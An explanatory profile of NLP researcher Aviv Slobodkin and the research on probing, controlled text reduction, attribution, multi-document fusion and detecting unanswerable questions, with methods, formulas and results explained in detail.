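# Aviv Slobodkin: career and research on faithful text generation

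## Who is Aviv Slobodkin, and where has Slobodkin worked?

Aviv Slobodkin is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that reads and writes human language. Slobodkin did doctoral work under Ido Dagan at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and the most recent papers, on geographic data, list Google Research as Slobodkin's affiliation. Much of the work in between concerns a practical problem with language models. When asked to summarize a few documents or answer a question from them, a model can produce text that reads well but is partly unsupported by the documents.

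Grounded generation is writing text whose content must come from given source documents. A hallucination is model output that its source or the facts do not support. If a model summarises fifty hotel reviews and praises a pool that no reviewer mentioned, the pool is a hallucination, and a reader can't spot it from the sentence alone. An attribution links a piece of generated text to the source text that supports it. With a good attribution, the reader can check a line or two instead of fifty reviews.

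Some of the work is on the internals of language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the hidden states, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain that information in an easily extracted form. The model may not use the information, though, and much of the debate about probing is over whether it does.

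Slobodkin earned a B.Sc. from the Technion in 2015 and an M.Sc. in computer science from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2021, with a thesis on semantically aware machine translation under Omri Abend. Slobodkin then moved to Bar-Ilan for a doctorate and was in its third year around the spring of 2024, working on controlled and attributable text generation and on factuality.

### Two papers at the Hebrew University

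Slobodkin's two earliest publications, written with Abend and Leshem Choshen, predate Slobodkin's interest in hallucination. One is about how easily a probe can give misleading results.

In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick had probed BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and concluded that it works through a sentence in the order of a textbook NLP pipeline: parts of speech in the low layers, then grammar, then meaning. Their measure was the "expected layer" of a task. Train a probe $P^{(l)}$ on the lowest $l$ layers, note how much the score improves with each added layer, and average the layer numbers with those improvements as weights:

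$$\Delta^{(l)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(l)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(l-1)}), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{layer} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{12} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{12} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

If adding layer 2 gains ten points, adding layer 6 gains another ten and no other layer helps, the expected layer is 4.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the earlier findings but disputed their interpretation. They suspected that the results were influenced by context length, the distance between the first and last token that a prediction involves. For example, recognising "New York" as a place involves two neighbouring tokens, while linking a verb to its subject may involve a span of fifteen. For several of the seven tasks they probed, including coreference (deciding which expressions refer to the same thing) and dependency parsing (finding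 which word governs which), the expected layer rose as context length increased. A task can therefore appear to be processed in a higher layer merely because its dataset has many examples with long contexts.

The clearest example compares dependency parsing with named entity recognition, the labelling of names of people, places and so on. Dependency parsing had the lower expected layer within every range of context lengths. But the order reverses if all the entity examples span three to five tokens and all the dependency examples span nine or more, an instance of Simpson's paradox. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

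Seven tasks allow 5,040 orderings. No choice of examples can produce most of them, and some of the 196 depend on mixes of lengths that no ordinary dataset would have. A more telling test gave both tasks in a pair the length distribution that one of them actually has, then compared them again. For one pair, the gap between expected layers grew more than fiftyfold, a change of 1.24 layers. For another it shrank by 86%, and some pairs switched order. These results make a ranking of raw averages poor evidence that BERT has a pipeline, though they don't prove that it lacks one. The authors recommend comparing tasks at matched lengths.

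The translation paper started from a different idea, that a model might translate better if it were given information about which words belong to the same event. In *Semantics-aware Attention Improves Neural Machine Translation*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) identified events using UCCA, a scheme for annotating meaning that Abend had developed with Ari Rappoport. UCCA divides a sentence into "scenes", each with one action or state and its participants. "I saw the dog that barked" has two scenes, *I saw the dog* and *dog barked*, and the dog belongs to both.

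Their model was a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each of its layers has several attention heads, which update each token's hidden state with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. The researchers changed one head in the fourth layer of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence. They multiplied its weights $S$ by a mask $M$, which is one where two words share a scene and zero elsewhere, so the head's output became $(S \odot M)V$, where $V$ holds the content to be mixed. This adds no trainable parameters but requires a separate parser to find the scenes. A variant applied the mask in the decoder, the half that writes the translation, so that whole scenes rather than single words would influence the next token.

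They tested translation from English into German, Russian, Turkish and Finnish. On average, the encoder version beat the ordinary Transformer in all four languages, sometimes by more than one point of BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a human translation. The gains were statistically consistent but mostly small. The masked model scored higher on seven of ten German test sets, by at most 0.35 points. For Turkish and Finnish, which are less like English, adding grammatical structure to the scenes improved results slightly more.

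The examples show the difference more clearly than the averages do. Given a sentence about kids the speaker "used to play with in the yard" and who "never got out", the baseline wrote that the speaker played with the yard and that the yard never got out. The masked model kept the kids connected to their clause. The researchers expected the method to help most on sentences with long-distance links, but the gain there was only slightly larger than elsewhere, so it is still unclear why the mask helps. The networks were also small even by the standards of the time, with four layers on each side.

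### Dagan's group at Bar-Ilan

Slobodkin's research subject changed with the move to Bar-Ilan. Dagan founded Bar-Ilan's NLP lab, and the university lists textual inference, the consolidation of information from several texts and interactive summarisation among Dagan's interests. It also credits Dagan and colleagues with establishing textual entailment recognition as a research paradigm. The task is to decide, given two texts, whether someone who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. For example, "The firm sold its last factory in May" entails that the firm once owned a factory, but not that it is bankrupt. Entailment is directly relevant to hallucination because a summary sentence is faithful, more or less, when the source entails it.

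Roit, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) also used entailment in *Explicating the Implicit*, to find the participants in an action when the text names them outside the sentence with the verb. Their method writes each candidate relation as a short standalone statement and tests whether the full passage entails it. It needs no training data made for this task, and hardly any exists. It outperformed some supervised systems on a document-level benchmark.

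Most of Slobodkin's regular co-authors worked in this lab. Eran Hirsch, another of Dagan's doctoral students, joined after more than a decade in the technology industry. Ori Ernst finished a doctorate there under Dagan and Jacob Goldberger, then became a postdoc at McGill University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Hirsch, Ernst, Paul Roit and Dagan co-wrote *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) with Slobodkin, who led the paper. It defined the task of turning a document with highlights into a coherent text that conveys all the highlighted content and nothing else.

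Hirsch has focused the most on attribution. Slobodkin, Hirsch, Arie Cattan, Tal Schuster and Dagan wrote *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), which introduces a method that picks the supporting source segments before writing each sentence. Hirsch then led work with Slobodkin, Dagan and three others on *LAQuer* (2025), which addresses how to trace any phrase a reader selects back to its source.

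Ernst's own research focuses on matching summaries to their source documents. In *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024) had annotators match the two by hand, using single propositions instead of whole sentences, and then used these matches to create test sets for at least six tasks. Slobodkin co-authored that paper and a 2025 paper, led by Ernst, about attributing sentences that contain errors.

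Avi Caciularu, who completed a Bar-Ilan doctorate in 2023 and became a research scientist at Google, worked with Slobodkin on two papers that year. One improved the models for Controlled Text Reduction. The other, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, examined whether a model's hidden states register that a question has no answer in the supplied passage. Slobodkin led that study, working with Caciularu, Dagan, Omer Goldman and Shauli Ravfogel. Ravfogel had already worked on probing. In a 2021 paper, Yanai Elazar, Ravfogel and others removed a piece of information from a model's hidden states to see whether its behaviour changed. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend had cited that paper in their critique of the BERT results.

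Slobodkin also co-wrote a position paper led by Goldman. By 2024, developers were advertising how much text their models could take in at once, and researchers were grouping very different tests under the label "long context". *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) argues that input length is a bad way to sort these tests. It proposes sorting them instead by *diffusion*, which is how hard it is to find the needed information in the input, and *scope*, which is how much needed information there is.

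Answering a question about the date on a contract in a 300-page case file takes one fact, which is easy to find if the word "contract" appears beside it. Working out which witnesses changed their story takes many passages, none of them clearly marked as relevant, even though the input is the same length. Tests of the first kind, known as needle-in-a-haystack tests, are easy to build. The paper's literature survey found very little work on tasks where the necessary information is both hard to find (high diffusion) and large in amount (high scope). The paper argues for these terms but reports no measurements of its own, so it does not show how much worse models perform as diffusion or scope grows. It does explain why a perfect needle-in-a-haystack score is weak evidence that a model can summarise a stack of documents.

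### Google Research

Slobodkin's path to Google began with research on images. The bibliography *Aviv Slobodkin* includes two 2024 papers on vision, one about commonsense riddles in pictures and one about the diversity of generated images. In April 2025, *RefVNLI* (Slobodkin, Taitelbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduced a metric for image generators. According to a note in the paper, Slobodkin did the work as an intern at Google Research. Its last author, Idan Szpektor, had completed a doctorate under Dagan in 2009.

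RefVNLI is a vision-language model with about three billion parameters. The "NLI" in its name is the usual abbreviation for natural language inference, another term for textual entailment. The model addresses a problem similar to faithfulness to a source, but for images. If a user supplies a photograph of a particular dog and asks for a picture of it lying on a rug, the generator can get the rug wrong or draw a different dog. RefVNLI scores these two possible errors separately.

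The hard part is teaching the model which differences matter. The team used pairs of video frames showing the same dog as positive examples, so that a change of pose or lighting would not count against a match, and pairs showing different dogs as negative examples. They also used software to repaint part of a subject while leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged, so that the model would learn to detect differences in markings and shape. For the text score, they changed one detail in an otherwise correct caption. These methods produced 1.2 million training examples.

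On images of objects, RefVNLI scored 85.7 for measuring subject preservation, against 79.4 for a rival that relies on paid calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score is the percentage chance that the metric ranks an image people accepted above one they rejected. The two were about level for measuring fidelity to the text, at 82.0 and 82.5, so RefVNLI's advantages are in subject preservation and cost.

Since then, Slobodkin's Google papers have been about geography. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for satellite imagery, population and the environment. An agent built on Google's Gemini combines them to answer questions such as which areas face both flooding and high social vulnerability. Slobodkin is one of twenty core contributors, who are listed alphabetically, so the list doesn't show who did what.

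*Enabling Intrinsic Reasoning over Dense Geospatial Embeddings with DFR-Gemma* (Zhang, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a language model to use geographic data without first turning it into text. An existing Google model condenses what is known about a postal code or county, from search trends to weather, into 330 numbers. Language models usually receive these numbers as text, which is long-winded and loses precision. Zhang, Slobodkin and colleagues instead trained a small network to convert the numbers into a handful of artificial tokens that Gemma, an open Google model, can process alongside ordinary words. They left Gemma itself unchanged. On questions that compare regions, accuracy was 72%, against 46% when Gemma read a written description of the data. The description baseline had no training on the task, so the gap is not all due to the format. On questions about a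 single region, a conventional decision-tree method with no language model did slightly better than DFR-Gemma, 81% to 79%.

The affiliations in these papers are the best evidence for Slobodkin's present position. Zhang and colleagues mark Xuechen Zhang as a student researcher but list Slobodkin under Google Research with no such note. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, October 2026) gives the same affiliation, also without a note, and lists Slobodkin second of ten core contributors. These listings suggest a regular research post, but neither paper gives a job title and the post is unconfirmed. The completion of Slobodkin's doctorate is also unconfirmed. The bibliography *Aviv Slobodkin*, which runs to April 2026, has a category for doctoral theses but lists none, though such databases miss many theses.

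In the October paper, Slonim and colleagues evaluate the agent from *Earth AI*, which now draws up a plan before it fetches any data. They gave it 76 open-ended problems of the kind that planners and relief agencies bring, and had a judge model compare the steps it carried out with workflows that human experts had written. With the Gemini 3.8 Flash model, the full agent scored 62.7 out of 100, while the same model with web search, maps and a calculator-like coding tool scored 3.3. Most of the difference came from the geographic tools, since the agent scored 52.2 with them but without the planning stage. With the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning did not improve the score. The scores measure whether the agent followed a sound procedure, not whether its final figures were right.

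Parts of the evaluation relate to Slobodkin's earlier subject. The judge gave no credit for a step if the model had supplied its inputs from memory, even if they were plausible. On UnivEARTH, a public set of 140 yes-or-no questions meant to require satellite data, a model with no data access answered 87 to 94% correctly because the answers were already in published articles. The agent is normally instructed to decline when a needed dataset is missing, but the researchers switched that behaviour off for the tests and removed clearly unsolvable problems. They did not measure how reliably it would recognise a question it cannot answer.

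## How can a model be made to write only what a reader has highlighted?

Writing a summary involves content selection, which means deciding which parts of the source to convey, and then putting those parts into words. Most neural summarisers do both at once, so when a fact is missing, nobody can tell whether it was left out during selection or lost in the writing. Selection is also partly a matter of taste, and two good editors will choose different facts from the same article. It is much easier to agree on whether a text conveys the chosen facts.

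Earlier researchers had built summarisers with a separate selection stage, but they mostly scored the finished summary. In *Controlled Text Reduction*, Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022) proposed studying the writing stage separately. Their model receives a document in which a person or another program has already highlighted passages. The same model could write for a student who highlights what matters for an exam or a lawyer who highlights the clauses in dispute.

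The output must convey nothing but the highlighted content, apart from the minimum of surrounding material that it needs to make sense, and it must convey all of it. The team measures the first requirement as faithfulness, the share of facts in the output that come from the highlights, and the second as coverage, the share of highlighted facts that reach the output. Here is a made-up news item with two highlights in bold:

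> **The council closed the Mill Street bridge** on Monday. Engineers had found **cracks in two of its supports**. Repairs will cost £3 million.

A correct output would be "The council closed the Mill Street bridge, which has cracks in two of its supports." If the model adds "and will cost £3 million to repair", it breaks the first requirement, even though the cost is true and an ordinary summary could include it. Writing only "The council closed the Mill Street bridge" breaks the second. The model also needs the whole document, in this case to find out what "its" refers to in "its supports".

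### Working backwards from summaries

Few documents with highlights and matching texts existed, and writing them from scratch is slow. The team instead took existing summaries and identified the parts of the source that each one conveys. They used those parts as the highlights and the summary as the target text.

For the development and test sets, 11 trained annotators worked through 488 pairs of news articles and summaries from DUC, a series of summarisation test collections. They split each summary sentence into facts and marked the smallest set of phrases in the article that expressed each fact. On pairs that all of them annotated, their highlights overlapped by 82%. Most disagreements arose because an article mentioned the same event twice. The dataset cost about $1,400.

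Training needs far more examples, so the team used an automatic aligner to highlight another 1,911 DUC pairs and about 285,000 from CNN and the Daily Mail. The aligner comes from Ernst's earlier paper, *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020). It matches single propositions because two sentences that share a fact usually also contain facts they don't share. Measured against the annotators' highlights, its highlights had a precision of 66% and a recall of 68%, meaning that about a third of the words it marked were wrong and it missed about a third of the words it should have marked.

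All these highlights reflect what a summariser thought important. A reader with a narrower interest might highlight quite different things, and the dataset doesn't test that.

### ROUGE and the first results

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure word overlap between two texts. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually compare a summary with one that a person wrote. Slobodkin and colleagues compared the output mainly with the highlights pasted together, which gives

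$$P = \frac{\text{LCS length}}{\text{words in output}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS length}}{\text{words in highlights}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The bridge highlights contain 13 words. The output that adds the cost has 22, including all 13, so its recall is 100% and its precision 59%. The output that omits the cracks has a precision of 100% and a recall of 54%. Even the correct output has a precision of only 87%, because it needs "which has" to join the highlights.

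The baseline was LED, a model designed for long inputs, which the team trained with a marker at each end of every highlight. Crowd-workers rated the fluency of its output on 100 documents at 4.58 out of 5. The same kind of model scored 3.12 when it saw the highlights without the document, and pasting the highlights together scored 2.76. ROUGE-L reversed this ranking. The version with the full document scored 57.9, the version that saw only highlights scored 69.7, and pasted highlights would score 100 by definition. A high ROUGE score is therefore of little use unless the text is also readable.

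The model did respond to the highlights. When the team replaced them with highlights from another person's summary of the same article, ROUGE-L against the original summary fell from 40.4 to 29.6, about the same as for a model with no highlights.

In a hand check of ten documents, only 52.48% of the facts in the model's output came from the highlights, and the output covered only 45.68% of the highlighted facts. For a model without highlights, the figures were 29.94% and 27.33%. Much of the first model's other content was still true to the article, which supported 85% of the facts in its output. A third of the unsupported facts came from joining highlights wrongly, the kind of error that would turn the bridge story into "the council cracked two of its supports".

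### The 2023 remedy

Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Add, don’t Miss*, attributed part of the problem to the training data. They estimated that about 30% of the content in the automatic highlights and the summaries did not match. A model trained on such pairs learns to skip highlights and add other material. The team switched to Flan-T5, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, and made three changes.

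The first change was to the data. The researchers kept the automatic highlights but had GPT-4 write a new summary for each set, so the text fitted the highlights even where the aligner had made odd choices. The prompt contained two worked examples showing how to list the highlights, group them into sentences and then write the summary. GPT-4 sometimes missed a highlight when it made the list, so the researchers supplied the list themselves.

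Next they added reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. They used an algorithm called Quark, which repeats the following cycle. The model writes outputs for the training documents and adds them to a pool. A reward function ranks the pool and splits it into eight grades, each with its own label. The model then trains to produce each output given its label, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In use, the finished model receives the label for the top grade. The reward alternated between ROUGE-L precision, which discourages additions, and ROUGE-L recall, which discourages omissions. In development tests, alternating the two gave a ROUGE-L of 70.4, against 67.3 for rewarding $F_1$ alone.

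The last change affects how the model picks words when it writes. Normally a model favours the token that seems likeliest to come next. Here, it also drafts a complete summary from each candidate token and checks how well that draft matches the highlights:

$$f(y_t) = \log P(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda \max g(y_{\le t+l},\, x_h)$$

The first term is the likelihood of the text so far, given the document $x$. In the second, $g$ is the ROUGE-L $F_1$ between a draft that runs $l$ tokens further and the highlights $x_h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $g$. Suppose the model has written "The council closed the Mill Street bridge". If the next word is "on", the draft might end "on Monday", with an $F_1$ of 0.64. If it is "which", the draft might mention the cracks and score 0.93, so "which" gets a larger boost. Generating these drafts makes the method slow.

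The team again counted facts by hand in ten documents:

| Model | Faithfulness (%) | Coverage (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED baseline | 65.8 | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| Flan-T5, original data | 71.1 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Flan-T5, GPT-4 data | 79.1 | 90.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4 data + reinforcement learning | 81.3 | 93.4 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4 data + look-ahead | 85.6 | 91.3 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4 data + both | 83.4 | 92.3 | 87.7 |

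GPT-4 data with look-ahead had the best F1 and faithfulness, while reinforcement learning gave the best coverage. Combining look-ahead with reinforcement learning gave results in between. The LED row isn't comparable with the 2022 figures because this version of LED was larger. The sample contained 195 highlighted facts, so a percentage point of coverage is about two facts, and the bottom three rows are too close to rank with confidence. The new data had a much clearer effect, raising coverage by nearly 17 points, or about 33 facts.

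ROUGE-L against the highlights was the reward, the look-ahead score and the main automatic measure, which rose from 54.4 for the baseline to 86.4 for the best model. A system optimized for a score will tend to do well on it, whether or not the text improves. ROUGE-L can also stay high when a summary is wrong. Adding "never" before "closed" in the correct bridge summary reverses its meaning, but precision only falls from 87% to 81% and recall stays at 100%.

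The hand count is better evidence because it compares facts instead of words. It also shows an improvement, but a smaller one. Adding look-ahead to the GPT-4 data raised ROUGE-L by 6.5 points and the hand-counted F1 by 3.7. Raters gave the model 4.54 out of 5 for coherence, so it was not just pasting highlights together. Still, ten documents is a small sample for checking a method so closely tuned to one score.

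### Letting a person choose

*SUMMHELPER* (2023) presents a web tool that Slobodkin, Niv Nachum and colleagues built around a Controlled Text Reduction model. Slobodkin and Nachum contributed equally. The tool suggests the 30% of sentences that a separate model rates most important. The user can accept or reject these or highlight other text, and the Controlled Text Reduction model turns the selection into a summary. The user can then edit the summary next to the source and point at a sentence to see the matching passages.

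In a first study, six people summarised two news articles each. They rated the summaries 4.7 out of 5 for covering their highlights and 4.2 for leaving out everything else. They rated the suggested highlights lower, at 3.7. Two participants wanted summaries that copied less of the original wording.

Six other people then compared SummHelper with a plainer tool that wrote a summary for them to correct. They took 11.1 minutes on average with SummHelper and 7.0 with the plain tool. Four of the six skimmed the article and accepted the plain tool's summary almost as it stood, but all six weighed each of SummHelper's suggestions and often kept only part of it. They strongly preferred SummHelper for controlling what went into the summary. The researchers recruited acquaintances and did not measure whether the summaries made with SummHelper were more accurate.

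### Eight reviews at once

With several sources, highlights can repeat or contradict each other. Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context*, extended the task to sets of eight reviews of a hotel or other business. They called this task Fusion-in-Context and released 1,000 examples and an evaluation method as a benchmark, FuseReviews. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, later included FuseReviews.

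The coverage rule had to change for reviews because a summary of eight of them can't repeat every remark. "Great food" may stand in for "great sushi", and "the rooms are clean" may cover separate comments on beds, bathrooms and windows. If one guest liked the service and another found the staff unprofessional, "the service was mostly good" can cover both. Annotators found the new rule harder to apply. Their highlights overlapped by about 62%, compared with 82% for the news articles. They often differed because they had chosen different remarks as examples of the same general point.

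Word overlap is a poor measure for this task, so the team built two others. For faithfulness, a model checks whether the highlights together entail each sentence of the output. For coverage, a second model checks whether the output contains each highlight. To teach this second model to recognise omissions, the team trained it on human summaries from which they had deleted the sentence matching a highlight.

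Three of the co-authors rated 100 outputs, and the team compared the human rankings with those of the automatic measures using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The new measures reached 0.67 for faithfulness, compared with 0.49 for ROUGE-L precision, and 0.50 for coverage, compared with 0.38 for ROUGE-L recall. This is some reason to distrust the ROUGE scores in the 2023 paper too, though reviews involve more rewording than a single news article.

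The new measures gave these results, with coherence rated by people:

| Model and input | Faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, highlighted reviews | 72.8 | 86.4 | 4.3 |
| Flan-T5, highlighted reviews, reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 82.0 | 4.1 |
| Flan-T5, highlights alone | 84.6 | 87.8 | 3.6 |
| Flan-T5, reviews without highlights | 53.7 | 76.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4, highlighted reviews, one example | 81.6 | 85.6 | 4.7 |

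As in 2022, a model that saw only the highlights followed them most closely, but its text read worst. GPT-4 followed the highlights almost as closely and wrote the most coherent text, with only one example in its prompt and no training on the task.

The team used Quark again for reinforcement learning, this time with the two new measures as rewards, but strangely, the scores on those measures went down. Faithfulness fell by almost 19 points. This is a different problem from the one that worried the team in 2023, which was that the model might improve its score without improving its text. Slobodkin and colleagues report the drop without explaining it and call for work on better rewards.

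### Choosing the highlights automatically

A person or a program still has to choose the highlights. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, by Ernst and colleagues, provides test sets for six tasks, including two that involve choosing passages. The test sets are based on 2,256 matches between summary statements and article passages, across 100 sets of news articles. When the task is to find important content, the correct answers are all the matched passages. When it is to find evidence for one summary statement, they are the passages matched to that statement. The other four tasks are grouping passages that say the same thing, planning the order of a summary, merging passages into a sentence, and writing a whole text from highlights.

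Small models trained for each task beat GPT-3.5 on five of the six. The exception was grouping, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.83 and the trained system 0.33. On finding important content, the trained model's F1 was 0.49 and GPT-3.5's was 0.31 at best. Low scores on that task are partly expected because the answer key records one summariser's choices, and another good summariser would have chosen differently.

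A year later, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025), with Slobodkin as third author, argued in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* that researchers should stop building a separate system for each kind of selection. In their scheme, a model receives the documents and a plain instruction, then copies out the relevant passages. The instruction might be to find the evidence for a claim or every sentence about the government's response to a hurricane. They converted six existing datasets to this format to create a benchmark.

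They also made 12,490 artificial training examples. GPT-4 wrote instructions for documents ranging from emails to computer code, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each selected passages. One version of the data keeps everything that any of the three selected, and the other keeps only what at least two selected. Training on the first version raised the average F1 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, from 41.9 to 45.7. Training it on the benchmark's other tasks instead lowered the score to 29.8, apparently because the model learned patterns specific to those tasks. The improvement seems to come from the variety of the artificial instructions, though two of the six tasks did not benefit.

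GPT-4, with two examples in its prompt, scored 52.2 without any extra training. But where a task had its own training data, the small model did better than the large ones. On finding evidence for medical claims, it scored 72.1 after training on both the task's own data and the artificial examples, while GPT-4 scored 58.6. When the selections were long, models given several documents at once tended to stop too early, and the team got fuller selections by giving them one document at a time.

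## Do language models register that a question has no answer in the text?

A reader may also ask a question that the source doesn't answer. In one example from SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, the passage places Norman architecture after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. The faithful reply is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, but a model may name a style anyway.

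In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues asked whether a model that invents an answer still has information in its hidden states that the question is unanswerable. They tested three instruction-following models, all much weaker than current ones: Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion).

The questions came from three datasets. In SQuAD 2.0, people wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, each with a Wikipedia article in which annotators marked the paragraph containing the answer. Answering MuSiQue's questions requires several paragraphs. To name the wife of the president born in Hawaii, for example, a model needs one paragraph on his birthplace and another on his marriage. In the unanswerable versions, at least one of the required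 paragraphs is missing.

The main score ignores whether an answer is right and counts only whether the model tried to answer. It is an F1 with "unanswerable" as the positive class, so its two ingredients are

$$P = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

The F1 score measures how well a model identifies unanswerable questions, so a model that answers everything scores zero, however good its answers are. The Natural Questions test set has 7,719 unanswerable questions and 3,489 answerable ones, so replying "unanswerable" every time gives a precision of 69%, a recall of 100% and a high F1 of 81.6.

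### A hint in the prompt

The plain prompt told the model to read the passage and answer the question. In the first experiment, the researchers added a sentence telling it to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, this raised Flan-T5's F1 from 5.7 to 85.6. Refusing every question would have scored only four points lower, but the published scores imply that the model declined about 81% of the unanswerable questions and 18% of the answerable ones.

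Those wrong refusals lowered the models' scores on answerable questions. The team measured word overlap with the correct answer, using a separate F1 score, and found that the hint reduced it by 8.3% on average. For Flan-T5 on Natural Questions, it fell from 80.0 to 68.2.

The hint's wording also mattered, and in development tests, asking for "IDK" gave worse results than asking for "unanswerable" or "N/A" for every model on every dataset. When the prompt included two worked examples, an explicit instruction usually helped more than making one of the examples unanswerable. On MuSiQue, Flan-T5 scored 74.2 with only the instruction and 51.3 with only the unanswerable example.

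Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore be obedience. These models had learned to follow instructions, and the plain prompt instructed them to answer.

### The model's other candidate answers

In the second experiment, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and examined all the final candidates from beam search, which builds several likely replies at once and outputs the highest-scoring one. If any candidate was an abstention, they replaced the model's answer with "unanswerable". With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4.

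A longer list of candidates is more likely to include an abstention by chance, which can hurt performance on answerable questions. The effect was small with three candidates, but with seven, exact match (the share of answers identical to the reference answer) fell by almost eight points in the worst case. The method did increase abstentions on unanswerable questions, but by much less than the hint did.

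### Reading the hidden states

For the third experiment, the team trained a linear probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset. It read the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the model's reply, before the model had written out an answer. With the plain prompt, every probe scored above 75:

| Model and method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
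| Flan-T5, plain prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Flan-T5, hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Flan-T5, probe | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Flan-UL2, hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Flan-UL2, probe | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML, plain prompt | 43.9 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| OPT-IML, hint | 85.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 |
| OPT-IML, probe | 82.8 | 85.5 | 75.5 |
| Always "unanswerable" | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

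The last row follows from the sizes of the test sets. It makes the Natural Questions results look less impressive, because every probe there scores within six points of a rule that ignores the question.

On SQuAD, the hint did slightly better than the probe for all three models, so the hidden states contained little usable information beyond what the models' answers showed when they were given the hint. On MuSiQue, however, Flan-UL2 scored 67.3 with the hint and 78.3 with the probe, which suggests that the model had information it failed to use even when prompted. But the probe was trained on 800 labelled examples from the same dataset and the model was given none, so part of the 11-point gap may come from what the probe learned about MuSiQue.

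Slobodkin and colleagues also projected the hidden states into three dimensions. Unanswerable questions that a model had wrongly answered tended to lie between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had correctly declined, which they took as a sign of uncertainty.

### Could the probe be using a shortcut?

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with unanswerability. As in Slobodkin's earlier study of BERT, the makeup of the dataset could explain part of the result.

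Natural Questions is the most worrying case because the team selected the answerable and unanswerable passages in different ways. For the answerable examples, it used the paragraph that annotators had marked. For the unanswerable ones, it used software to pick the remaining paragraph of the article that was closest in meaning to the question. The two classes may therefore differ in length, in their position in the article or in how closely they match the question, and a probe could learn any of these differences.

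The team's baseline doesn't address this. Probes on the first layer scored between 15 and 48, far below those on the last layer, but the first layer represents a single token without its context. A probe there has no access to the rest of the passage, so it couldn't use a shortcut in the passage either. A classifier given only the words of the question and passage would have been a more useful comparison.

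Transfer between datasets is better evidence. A probe trained on one dataset scored lower on the others, but still well above the first-layer scores, which suggests that the results don't depend on a quirk of a single dataset. Transfer between Natural Questions and MuSiQue is weaker evidence of this because the team chose replacement paragraphs for both by similarity. Transfer to and from SQuAD is more convincing because people wrote its unanswerable questions, though a probe that measured how well a question matches its passage might do reasonably well on all three.

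The similarity method also produced some wrong labels. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) checked 25 "unanswerable" Natural Questions examples that their detector had misclassified and found that 11 were mislabeled. One example paired the question of where the ileum is with a passage that described it as the last part of the small intestine.

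### Erasing the signal

The fourth experiment tested whether the model used information about answerability by erasing it from the hidden states. The erasure method changes these states as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover answerability from them. The researchers applied it to Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, only at the first step of writing the reply. F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. When they counted the model as abstaining if any of three candidate replies was an abstention, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7.

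The erasure also lowered exact match on answerable questions from 87.1 to 82.0. (An appendix gives 79.4 instead of 87.1 for what seems to be the same unmodified model, so the size of this loss is uncertain.) Any change to a hidden state may disturb a model a little, and the model's tendency to abstain under the plain prompt was already weak, so a small disturbance might have been enough to reduce it. Neither the paper nor its appendices include the natural control, which is to erase a random direction, or one that carries unrelated information, and see whether F1 falls as far. Still, abstention dropped much more than accuracy on answerable questions, so the erased direction probably does influence abstention, at least in this model on this dataset.

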